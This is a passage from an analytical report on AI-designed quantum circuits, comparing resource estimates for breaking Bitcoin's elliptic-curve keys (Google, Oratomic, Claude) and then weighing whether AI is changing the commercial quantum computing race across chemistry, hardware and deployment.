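- Failures: if each addition fails on 0.02 per cent of inputs, 32 additions fail on at most 0.64 per cent. The bound on the resulting disturbance is $2\sqrt{0.0064}$, or 0.16, so the attack's chance of success falls by at most 16 percentage points.
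- Time: at 15 microseconds per Toffoli, one run takes about 32 minutes.
- Physical qubits: Google's estimate allows up to 417 physical qubits for each logical one in the smaller version and 345 in the larger. For 951 logical qubits, that gives between 330,000 and 400,000.

The failure allowance turns out to matter very little, because the attacker can repeat a failed run.

| Circuit used for the additions | Toffoli gates | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Time |
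|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 90 million | 1,200 | Under 500,000 | 23 minutes |
| Google, fewer gates | 70 million | 1,450 | Under 500,000 | 18 minutes |
| Claude (rough calculation) | 128 million | About 950 | 330,000–400,000 | 32 minutes |
| Luo and colleagues (same method) | 2.2 billion | About 850 | 290,000–360,000 | 9 hours |

Relative to Luo and colleagues' compact circuit, nearly all of the 17-fold reduction carries over to the full attack, because the attack consists almost entirely of additions. The run time falls from nine hours to half an hour. But an attacker would compare Claude's circuit with the best alternative, and Google's estimate from March has 30 per cent fewer gates. Against that estimate, Claude's circuit would use about a fifth fewer logical qubits but take 42 per cent longer to run. That is a useful option for an engineer short of qubits, but far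 less than a 17-fold reduction in the resources an attack needs.

The saving in physical qubits is probably smaller than the table suggests, because some physical qubits make magic states and would still be needed, and a longer run requires slightly lower error rates. The gate count could also be too low. If Claude's circuit needed 30 per cent more gates to add a point held in superposition, as Long and colleagues' circuit did, the attack would take about 167 million Toffolis and 42 minutes.

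A competing 893-qubit point-addition circuit from ECDSA.Fail had appeared the day before the preprint. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) examined the circuit and a claim that it would cut physical qubits by 25 per cent. Simple scaling from Google's 1,200 logical qubits gives about that percentage, but is open to the same objection about qubits used for other purposes. If Google's limit works out at about 2.8 million Toffolis per addition, the 893-qubit circuit uses fewer gates and fewer qubits than Claude's. Claude's circuit would then no longer be on the frontier, unless differences in interface or counting rules explain the gap.

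### Oratomic's 10,000 atoms

A second estimate from the spring is much lower, at as few as 10,000 qubits. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated what the attack would need on a machine made of single atoms held in place by laser light. All nine researchers, including John Preskill, are affiliated with Oratomic, a company in Pasadena.

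They reused earlier circuits, including Google's, and saved physical qubits by changing the error correction. Their codes pack many logical qubits into one block. One block stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 atoms, fewer than four atoms each, while Google's design allots several hundred physical qubits to each logical one. These codes need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to wire on a chip but possible with atoms, because atoms can be moved next to one another during the computation.

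The smallest number of atoms and the shortest running time belong to different designs. Cain and colleagues considered designs with roughly 10,000 to 26,000 atoms, whose running times differ by a factor of about 100. The fastest takes 10 days, although the abstract gives "just a few days" for 26,000 atoms. The slowest would therefore take about 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Reports that mention only the 10,000 atoms leave out this longer running time.

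The estimate also assumes hardware that nobody has assembled:

- Error rates: Cain and colleagues assume one error per thousand operations. At that level they could not simulate their largest code directly, so they extrapolated from higher error rates to about one failure in 100 billion cycles.
- Speed: they assume that each round of error checks takes 1 millisecond. A recent experiment took several milliseconds on a smaller system.
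- Scale: experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but without computing on them. The largest fault-tolerant demonstrations used up to 500 qubits.

A ten-day run contains 864 million one-millisecond cycles, so at the extrapolated rate the memory would fail in just under 1 per cent of runs. If the true rate were 100 times higher, it would fail in more than half of them.

Babbush and colleagues' objection about speed applies here. They expect machines built from atoms or trapped ions to manage only at-rest attacks at first, because these work 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than superconducting qubits. A slow machine would need about 2.5 million physical qubits to make magic states quickly enough for an on-spend attack. They were also sceptical of low-qubit designs for superconducting chips that use similar codes, because these designs need connections that engineers have not yet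 demonstrated and, in one case, lack efficient decoders. The objection about connections is weaker for movable atoms.

Claude's circuit uses fewer logical qubits than Google's, but it might not reduce the number of physical qubits needed for memory in this design. Google's 1,200-qubit circuit fits in the block that holds 1,224 logical qubits, and the next smaller block holds 744. Claude's circuit needs about 950, so it would use the same block as Google's while running 42 per cent more gates.

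Other groups have published estimates in the same range. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion quantum computers, modelled an attack on 256-bit elliptic-curve signatures that would take 20,000 qubits and under 26 days. Thompson (2026), in *Could 30,000 Qubits Put Exposed Bitcoin Keys at Risk?*, reported an October estimate of about 30,000 specialised qubits and roughly an hour. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* estimates that breaking RSA with 2,048-bit keys would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. Cat qubits are built to suppress one type of error in the hardware, which leaves less for the error-correcting code to correct.

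Physical qubits are not equivalent across these designs, so ranking the designs by qubit count would be a mistake. The counts still show how much depends on the hardware. Google's estimate is about 50 times the count for Oratomic's smallest machine, while replacing Google's circuit with Claude's changes the count by a fifth at most.

### Whether the test used Bitcoin's curve

Bitcoin and Ethereum both use the curve secp256k1, as Babbush and colleagues confirm. 林 describes Claude's test circuit as a point addition on a curve over a 256-bit prime field. That description fits both secp256k1 and P-256, the curve in Cain and colleagues' estimate, so Claude may have worked on Bitcoin's curve, but the description does not confirm it.

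The choice of curve matters more for comparing the circuit with others than for assessing the threat. Some competition entries rely on the special form of Bitcoin's prime, but an attack would follow the same steps on either curve. Elliptic curves also protect web connections, software updates, electronic passports and remote access to servers, so a working attack would affect far more than Bitcoin.

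Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve keys to sign transactions, not to encrypt them, so the word "encryption" is misleading here. An attacker who recovered a private key could forge a signature and take the coins. The attack requires the public key, which for many owners stays hidden behind a cryptographic hash until they spend. Bitcoin mining does not depend on elliptic curves, and Babbush and colleagues consider a quantum attack on it infeasible.

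### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic's models found new mathematical attacks in 2026, but in separate work that readers could easily confuse with the quantum circuit project. In July, the company described two of these attacks, which the LessWrong post *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* discusses. One was against a deliberately weakened version of AES, and the other was against HAWK, one of nine remaining candidates in a US programme to standardise additional post-quantum signature schemes. HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its previous security, which removes much of its appeal.

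The papers of 30 November describe a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that the attack weakens this mathematics only slightly. Inquisitr quotes an MIT cryptographer as saying the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

The October circuits perform point addition, which matters for elliptic-curve cryptography, the kind organisations are trying to leave. These attacks concern HAWK and the two lattice standards, which belong to the cryptography they are moving to. A quantum attack on elliptic curves that needs fewer resources is a reason to leave sooner, whereas a weakness in a replacement is a reason to check its key sizes or choose another one. Someone who combines the results as "AI is breaking encryption" could easily put off the move by mistake.

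Elliptic curves may also face mathematical attacks that need no quantum computer. A paper posted on 24 November describes an algorithm for discrete logarithms that runs in subexponential time, meaning that the work grows less than exponentially with key length. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, 菅野 examines whether the algorithm really breaks ECDSA, a signature scheme used by Bitcoin. The growth rate alone does not settle this, since a subexponential algorithm can still take an impossible number of steps for a 256-bit key. But the paper is a good reason to apply "nothing is broken" only to the October circuits, not to everything published that autumn.

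### The case for moving early

To decide when to adopt post-quantum cryptography, an organisation has to compare the time it needs to replace its systems, plus the time its data must then stay secret, with the time until someone has a large enough quantum computer. If a hospital needs 8 years to switch and its records must stay private for 20 years after that, it is already late if such a machine will exist within 28 years. The secrecy period counts because an eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Signatures are less exposed because nobody can forge one until the machine exists.

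Claude's circuit hardly changes the second period, since Google had already described an attack with fewer gates. The long run of improvements is better evidence that this period is getting shorter. Cain and colleagues find that the number of physical qubits needed for Shor's algorithm has fallen by five orders of magnitude in two decades. The October results also show that an AI model can find a new design for the most resource-intensive step in about two days. A security planner who assumes that today's estimates will hold for ten years is taking a considerable risk.

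Babbush and colleagues accept that estimates cannot fall indefinitely. A smaller estimate also brings an attack closer only if engineers can build the machine it describes, and even the 10,000-atom design is well beyond any system that has run fault-tolerant operations. The October circuits change nothing for someone using a bank's website today.

The two readings are compatible, and the US agencies took much the same position on the later findings. They saw no immediate, widespread threat, but the NSA urged owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

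The replacements already protect some internet traffic and blockchain transactions, though they use more resources than elliptic-curve signatures. In Bitcoin, past proposals that increased the network's bandwidth needs have led to disputes and even splits, so reaching agreement could take longer than writing the software. Some coins will stay exposed whatever the community decides, because many owners have lost their private keys and cannot move their coins to a safer address. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that displays the public key, and estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins in total are dormant and vulnerable.

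## Commercial advantage and the claim that AI is changing the quantum race

A government might pay almost any price for a machine that breaks its rivals' encryption keys, but most other customers will buy whichever computer, quantum or ordinary, gives them a good enough answer for less money. Eurasia Review published an article on this commercial side, arguing that AI is reshaping the quantum race before the hardware is ready. Searches did not find the article's author, date or text, so only its general claim can be examined here.

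The claim has three premises: better circuit design has greatly reduced the resources that useful algorithms need, AI now speeds up that design, and hardware remains the limit. The conclusion is that companies and countries gain or lose ground before anyone has a useful machine. The premises are largely true, but they are not enough to support the conclusion, because a circuit that everyone can download does not obviously put anyone ahead.

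### What would count as an advantage

A quantum computer has a quantum advantage on a task if it does the task better than any available classical computer. It has a commercial advantage if, in addition, someone would pay for the result and the price is competitive. Let $C_Q$ be the full cost of getting an answer from the quantum computer, $C_C$ the cost of an equally useful answer from a classical one, and $V$ what the answer is worth to the customer. Commercial advantage then requires

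$$C_Q < C_C \quad\text{and}\quad C_Q < V.$$

If no classical method can produce an equally useful answer, only the second condition matters.

The quantum cost is roughly

$$C_Q \approx R \times N \times t \times r,$$

where $R$ is the number of runs, $N$ the number of Toffoli gates in each run, $t$ the time per gate and $r$ the hourly price of a machine with enough logical qubits. A resource estimate supplies $N$ and the number of logical qubits. The gate time and the price belong to a machine that nobody has built, and the estimate contains no information about the classical cost or the value of the answer.

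Suppose a chemical company needs the energies of 100 versions of a molecule, each calculation takes two hours, and a suitable quantum computer rents for $5,000 an hour. The calculations would cost $1 million. A circuit with a tenth of the gates would reduce that to $100,000, but the company would still have no reason to switch if a classical approximation were accurate enough and cost $20,000.

AI may also reduce the computation that classical methods require. Kohli and colleagues write that language models are rapidly advancing classical algorithms, while their use in quantum computing has lagged because quantum programs are harder to check. If a model improves a classical method, the competing quantum method must perform better to offer an advantage.

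A task can also show quantum advantage without having commercial value. Few customers have a use for samples from the output of random quantum circuits, for example. Researchers have studied this sampling extensively because it is provably hard for classical computers under reasonable assumptions, as Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) explains.

Several people close to the work have distinguished between these ideas. Gu and colleagues present better circuits as one of several requirements for useful quantum advantage. They begin their abstract by noting the effort going into large-scale machines, then write that such an advantage "also requires the development of efficient quantum algorithms".

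Google made a similar point about its own agents' circuits, stressing that the results reflect only lower resource requirements, according to *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026) from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. But the article's headline calls the largest reduction a 290-fold speed-up. That figure is how much the product of the qubit and T-gate counts fell. The T-gate count alone fell about 119-fold, and nobody has timed either circuit on a quantum computer.

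A month before the preprint, Lu Zhaoyang, executive dean of a research institute in Shanghai, called quantum computing "very hyped" but "actually quite 'raw'", according to ChinaTechNews' *Top Chinese Physicist Cautions Against Quantum Computing Hype for AI Models* (2026). Lu said that its practical uses are largely confined to certain cryptographic problems and the simulation of quantum systems, and that there is no universally recognised evidence of a practical speed-up in finance. The later paper on derivative pricing does not provide such evidence, since it improves part of a quantum algorithm without comparing the whole algorithm with a bank's existing software.

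Of the preprint's eight tasks, those in chemistry and quantum simulation fall within the second of Lu's two areas, where the commercial case is easiest to imagine. The optimisation tasks are further from commercial use because classical optimisation software is cheap, widely used and still improving.

### FeMoco and the record of better circuits

The strongest evidence for the first premise comes from FeMoco, the metal cluster in one of Google's benchmarks. The enzyme that contains it makes ammonia at ordinary temperatures, while the fertiliser industry needs heat and high pressure. Chemists want to know how the enzyme does this, but the cluster's strongly interacting electrons are hard to simulate with classical methods.

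In 2017, Markus Reiher and colleagues published a design that would need about 50 trillion Toffoli gates to calculate FeMoco's energy. The estimate has since fallen nearly 150,000-fold, to about 340 million. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli, the speed Babbush and colleagues assumed for a superconducting machine, the calculation would take 24 years with the 2017 design and about 85 minutes with the later one. No plausible improvement in hardware speed alone would have shortened the calculation by as much.

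Most of the reduction happened before language models were designing circuits like these. Joonho Lee and colleagues had brought the figure to roughly 5 billion by 2021, a 10,000-fold reduction in four years. Much of the progress came from representing the molecule differently. Describing the repulsion between electrons takes one number for every combination of four orbitals, the regions that electrons can occupy, so a model with 54 orbitals needs about 8.5 million numbers. Lee and colleagues approximated this table with much smaller ones, so the circuit had far less data to load.

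The designers also used more qubits to reduce the number of gates. Reiher and colleagues' design used about 110 logical qubits, while Lee and colleagues' 2021 design used more than 2,000. The extra qubits hardly detract from such a large reduction in gates, but a machine with 500 logical qubits could not have run the 2021 design.

FeMoco therefore strongly supports the first premise, but it also shows why a low estimate is not a commercial advantage. An 85-minute run would give one energy for one arrangement of the atoms. Chemists would need energies for many arrangements to work out how the reaction proceeds. Someone would then have to turn that knowledge into a catalyst that works in a factory, and nobody can reliably price even the first step of that process.

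### How much AI has added so far

AI has made circuit design faster. AI agents can now find savings within days, whereas Kohli and colleagues write that such reductions have historically taken many years of sustained work. The method is also spreading quickly. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) applies language models to the quantum attack on RSA and cites both the preprint and Khattar and colleagues' paper.

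The size of the gains is less striking. Google's agents reduced the computing resources needed for three complete scientific simulations by factors of 2.5 to 12. The estimated resources needed to simulate FeMoco fell by an average factor of ten a year between 2017 and 2021, so the best of the three results is about equal to one year of human progress in that period. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they started from good designs, which leave less room for improvement than early ones.

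What the agents were allowed to change also matters. For the enzyme cytochrome P450, the researchers fixed the molecule's mathematical representation in the specification. They acknowledge that this ruled out the kind of advance behind recent gains in quantum chemistry, including Lee and colleagues' work. For the light-sensitive molecule, they required the circuit to be correct even on physically impossible states, so that the comparison with the earlier design would be fair. A looser specification might have allowed much larger savings.

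The second premise is therefore sound if it means that AI finds useful ways to reduce computing requirements more quickly. The evidence does not yet support the stronger claim that AI will repeat, within months, the 10,000-fold reduction in the computing resources needed to simulate FeMoco. Google's competition may be a better test because participants can change how FeMoco is represented as well as the circuit.

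### What the machines can do

At the end of 2025, according to Quantum Frontiers, IBM and Google had superconducting processors with more than 100 qubits and nearly one error per thousand two-qubit operations. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines were more accurate and had more connections between qubits, but ran orders of magnitude more slowly. Neutral-atom machines had many qubits and were less accurate, though improving. IBM's Nighthawk processor, unveiled that November, has 120 qubits and can run circuits 30 per cent more complex than its predecessor, according to The Innovator.

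A year later, IBM, IQM and Rigetti were all aiming for systems of around 1,000 qubits, according to The Quantum Space's *Quantum Hardware 2026* (2026), which also describes a move towards modular machines. These are physical qubits. A thousand of them would make roughly 120 logical qubits at the ratio of about eight to one in Quantinuum and JPMorganChase's experiment, but two or three at the ratio of several hundred to one in Google's design for breaking Bitcoin's keys.

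Error correction has improved at least as much as qubit counts. Google's Willow chip operated below the error-correction "threshold", the physical error rate below which adding more qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable. The Innovator points out that Google demonstrated this for quantum memory and not for logic gates. A useful algorithm has to store values safely and also perform a very large number of operations on them.

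Kohli and colleagues write that many of the most promising applications need thousands of logical qubits and between a billion and a million billion operations, while early fault-tolerant machines may run about a million. They say the simulations their agents improved "still demand far more resources" than those machines will have. The table's gate counts for their two simulations come from dividing the reported product of qubits and gates by the number of qubits.

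| Machine or calculation | Logical qubits | Operations or gates |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase experiment | 12 | Not fully protected against faults |
| Early fault-tolerant machine, projected | – | About 1 million operations |
| FeMoco, lowest estimate given above | – | About 340 million Toffolis |
| Cytochrome P450, after the agents' work | 333 | About 1.3 billion T gates |
| Fusion fuel, after the agents' work | 4,338 | About 106 billion T gates per run, for 500 runs |

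The enzyme calculation is the most commercially interesting one in the table. A drug company could use better predictions of how cytochrome P450 enzymes react with a new compound. Common classical approximations disagree about the order of the energy levels involved, which suggests that a more reliable calculation would be worth paying for. The enzyme calculation needs only 333 logical qubits, down from 481.

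The number of gates is a much bigger obstacle. At the error rate Quantinuum reported in October, 1.3 billion gates would produce about 6,500 errors per run. If the company repeated its twelvefold improvement four more times, the average would fall to about one error in every three runs, but no one has shown that the improvement would continue that far.

The fusion calculation is far out of reach. Its 500 runs need about 53 trillion T gates in total. If four T gates count as one Toffoli, as in Kohli and colleagues' accounting, and each Toffoli takes 15 microseconds, one machine would need more than six years to finish them. The agents' 12-fold saving matters because the earlier design would have taken over 50 years, but both versions are too slow for commercial use.

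The third premise therefore holds, though the limit is moving. The news agency AFP reports in Digital Journal's *Quantum leap* (2026) that actual uses are now expected within years rather than decades, after several earlier predictions failed. The Harvard physicist Evelyn Hu told the Harvard Office of Technology Development that the field is "so much farther ahead" than anyone could have imagined in 2018. Such statements are weaker evidence than a demonstrated error rate, but Quantinuum's recent progress makes them easier to believe.

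### AI is also improving the hardware

Engineers use the same AI models to work on quantum hardware as well as software, and the QuEra laser project is the clearest example. "Before the hardware is ready" wrongly suggests that AI has changed only the software and that hardware progress still depends on physicists alone.

The atoms in QuEra's computers respond properly only to light of a precise frequency, so each laser must stay "locked" to a reference. A vibration or a change in temperature can break the lock, and the computer cannot work normally until the lock is restored. Claude's software restored it in 695 of QuEra's 700 trials. Dexter (2026) covered the project in *ИИ научился настраивать квантовый компьютер, и делает это гораздо быстрее человека* on 30 August, about six weeks before the circuit preprint appeared.

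Five failures in 700 is one in 140. If a machine had one such fault a day and real faults resembled those in the trials, it would need a specialist about once every four and a half months. QuEra described the project in the title of its announcement as speeding up "commercial-grade" deployments. The software makes an existing machine available for more hours, but it does not add qubits or make gates more accurate.

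IBM has used AI agents on a problem closer to error correction. An error-corrected computer continually measures some of its qubits, and a classical chip called a decoder uses the results to work out which errors have occurred. The decoder has to keep up with the measurements. If the machine produces a round of results every microsecond and the decoder needs two microseconds for each, it will be a second behind after a million rounds. Two days after Anthropic's post, Ivezic (2026) reported in *AI Chip Design* that IBM's agents had designed decoder chips with an estimated delay 52 times shorter, at a cost of $26. Ivezic also examines how far the designs are from real-time operation. The delays are estimates, so they have some of the same limits as the resource estimates for circuits.

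Other groups are working on the error-correcting codes and the circuits that operate them. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes one project. Sweet (2026), in *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI*, describes a $12 million Harvard-led project on codes and decoders that brings together MIT, Cornell, three national laboratories and technology companies. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. QuEra (2026) announced on 23 November that it was one of the partners.

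This objection is more to the wording of the thesis than to its substance. If AI shortens the wait for hardware as well as reducing what the hardware must do, its effect on the race could be larger than the thesis implies. But AI's hardware results so far are in maintenance, control and decoding. Building a machine with 100 times as many qubits also takes factories, lasers, refrigerators and time, and there is much less evidence that AI has sped up that construction.

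### Who benefits from a public circuit

The argument is weakest in its last step, from more efficient circuits to a change in competitors' relative positions. Gu and colleagues published their preprint and code, and Kohli and colleagues released their Lean library, specifications and verified solutions, so any company or government can use them. If the requirements fall by the same factor for every competitor, they all get closer to their goal but their order stays the same.

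A public circuit can still help some kinds of machine more than others. Claude's elliptic-curve circuit uses fewer qubits than Google's but more gates, which is an advantage on a fast machine with few qubits, such as a superconducting one, but a disadvantage on a slow machine with plenty of them. For example, an attack that takes ten days on neutral atoms with Google's circuit would take about two weeks with Claude's. QuEra, the only hardware company linked to the preprint, builds neutral-atom machines, so this circuit would probably help its competitors more. The seven tasks in which both qubit and gate counts fell do not involve this trade-off.

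The choice of score has similar effects. Kohli and colleagues expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines and suggest weighting the two differently. On machines that can run many T gates at once, the number of gates that must run one after another may matter more than the total. A company that owns a quantum computer can ask its agents to optimise a circuit for that machine, and the result will fit it better than a general-purpose public circuit.

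AI seems to be making secrecy a less effective way to keep an advantage. Google withheld its point-addition circuit in March, but by late July competitors in ECDSA.Fail, many of them using AI agents, had published one with a lower reported Toffoli–qubit product. Withholding the circuit gave Google a lead of about four months, which is short for a race that may last another decade.

The ability to produce such circuits may be a more lasting advantage. Google has a leading AI laboratory and a quantum hardware team, and both contributed to Kohli and colleagues' paper. Its researchers can work together to choose a problem, write the specification, run the agents and design the machine. A hardware company without its own model can buy access to one, as QuEra did with Claude, but it then depends on what AI companies decide to sell. The best argument that AI is changing the quantum race is therefore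 based on who has the models and the experts, not on any circuit in the preprint.

Companies were repositioning well before October. In *The Great Superconducting Qubit Consolidation*, written in April, Marchenkova (2026) discusses Google's purchase of Atlantic Quantum and D-Wave's purchase of Quantum Circuits, and rejects the view that these deals prove superconducting qubits have lost to atoms and ions. Both buyers were acquiring hardware designs and the people who make them. Positions do shift before useful machines exist, as the thesis holds, but these shifts had other causes.

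Governments are also funding quantum computing before it is mature. The European Commission plans to set aside up to €50 billion for quantum computing and AI together, to avoid falling behind the United States and China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026). The joint budget is consistent with the idea that the two now advance together, but it could equally be a convenient way to fund two fashionable technologies.

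### A race to deploy

It is hard to say who is ahead without deciding what the race is for. *Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici, 2026) begins with an adversary storing secrets until a machine can decrypt them. For that purpose, one secret working computer might be enough, even if it made no money. A company selling chemistry calculations needs a machine that works every day on problems its customers have, at a price they will accept.

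Some commentators think commercial competition has already moved beyond laboratory records. Anderson (2026), in *The quantum computing race is becoming a deployment race*, sees discussion shifting from theoretical potential to practical application. In November, the Australian startup Diraq was testing a small silicon-based quantum computer in a commercial data centre in Sydney. Digital Journal's *Quantum could solve AI energy drain, says tech founder* (2026) describes this as the first field test of its kind. According to The Innovator, IBM has offered quantum computers over the internet for nearly a decade and has paying users in finance, pharmaceuticals and logistics.

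These customers are real, but their payments do not establish a commercial advantage. That would require customers to be willing to keep paying for the answers alone. A bank may instead rent time on a quantum computer to train its staff, test software or avoid starting late, even if a laptop would solve the same problem faster.

Deployment could still decide who wins later, because a company with machines in customers' buildings learns which parts fail and what customers want to calculate. It can also run better circuits as soon as the hardware allows. On this view, Claude's laser software has so far done more for QuEra's commercial position than the circuit preprint has, because it makes a machine QuEra already has cheaper to run.

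An early lead may not last, however. In ChinaTalk's *The Quantum Industrial Base*, Zachary Yerushalmi, who runs the American quantum consortium Elevate Quantum, says of the technology, "We are pre-transistor." He expects the next phase to require reinventing the supply chain, even if many of today's types of machine succeed. One example is the photonic integrated circuit, a chip that handles light as an ordinary chip handles electrical signals. Neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines depend heavily on lasers and optics, so a company that learned to put those parts on a chip could overtake one that has better quantum circuits and more customers today.
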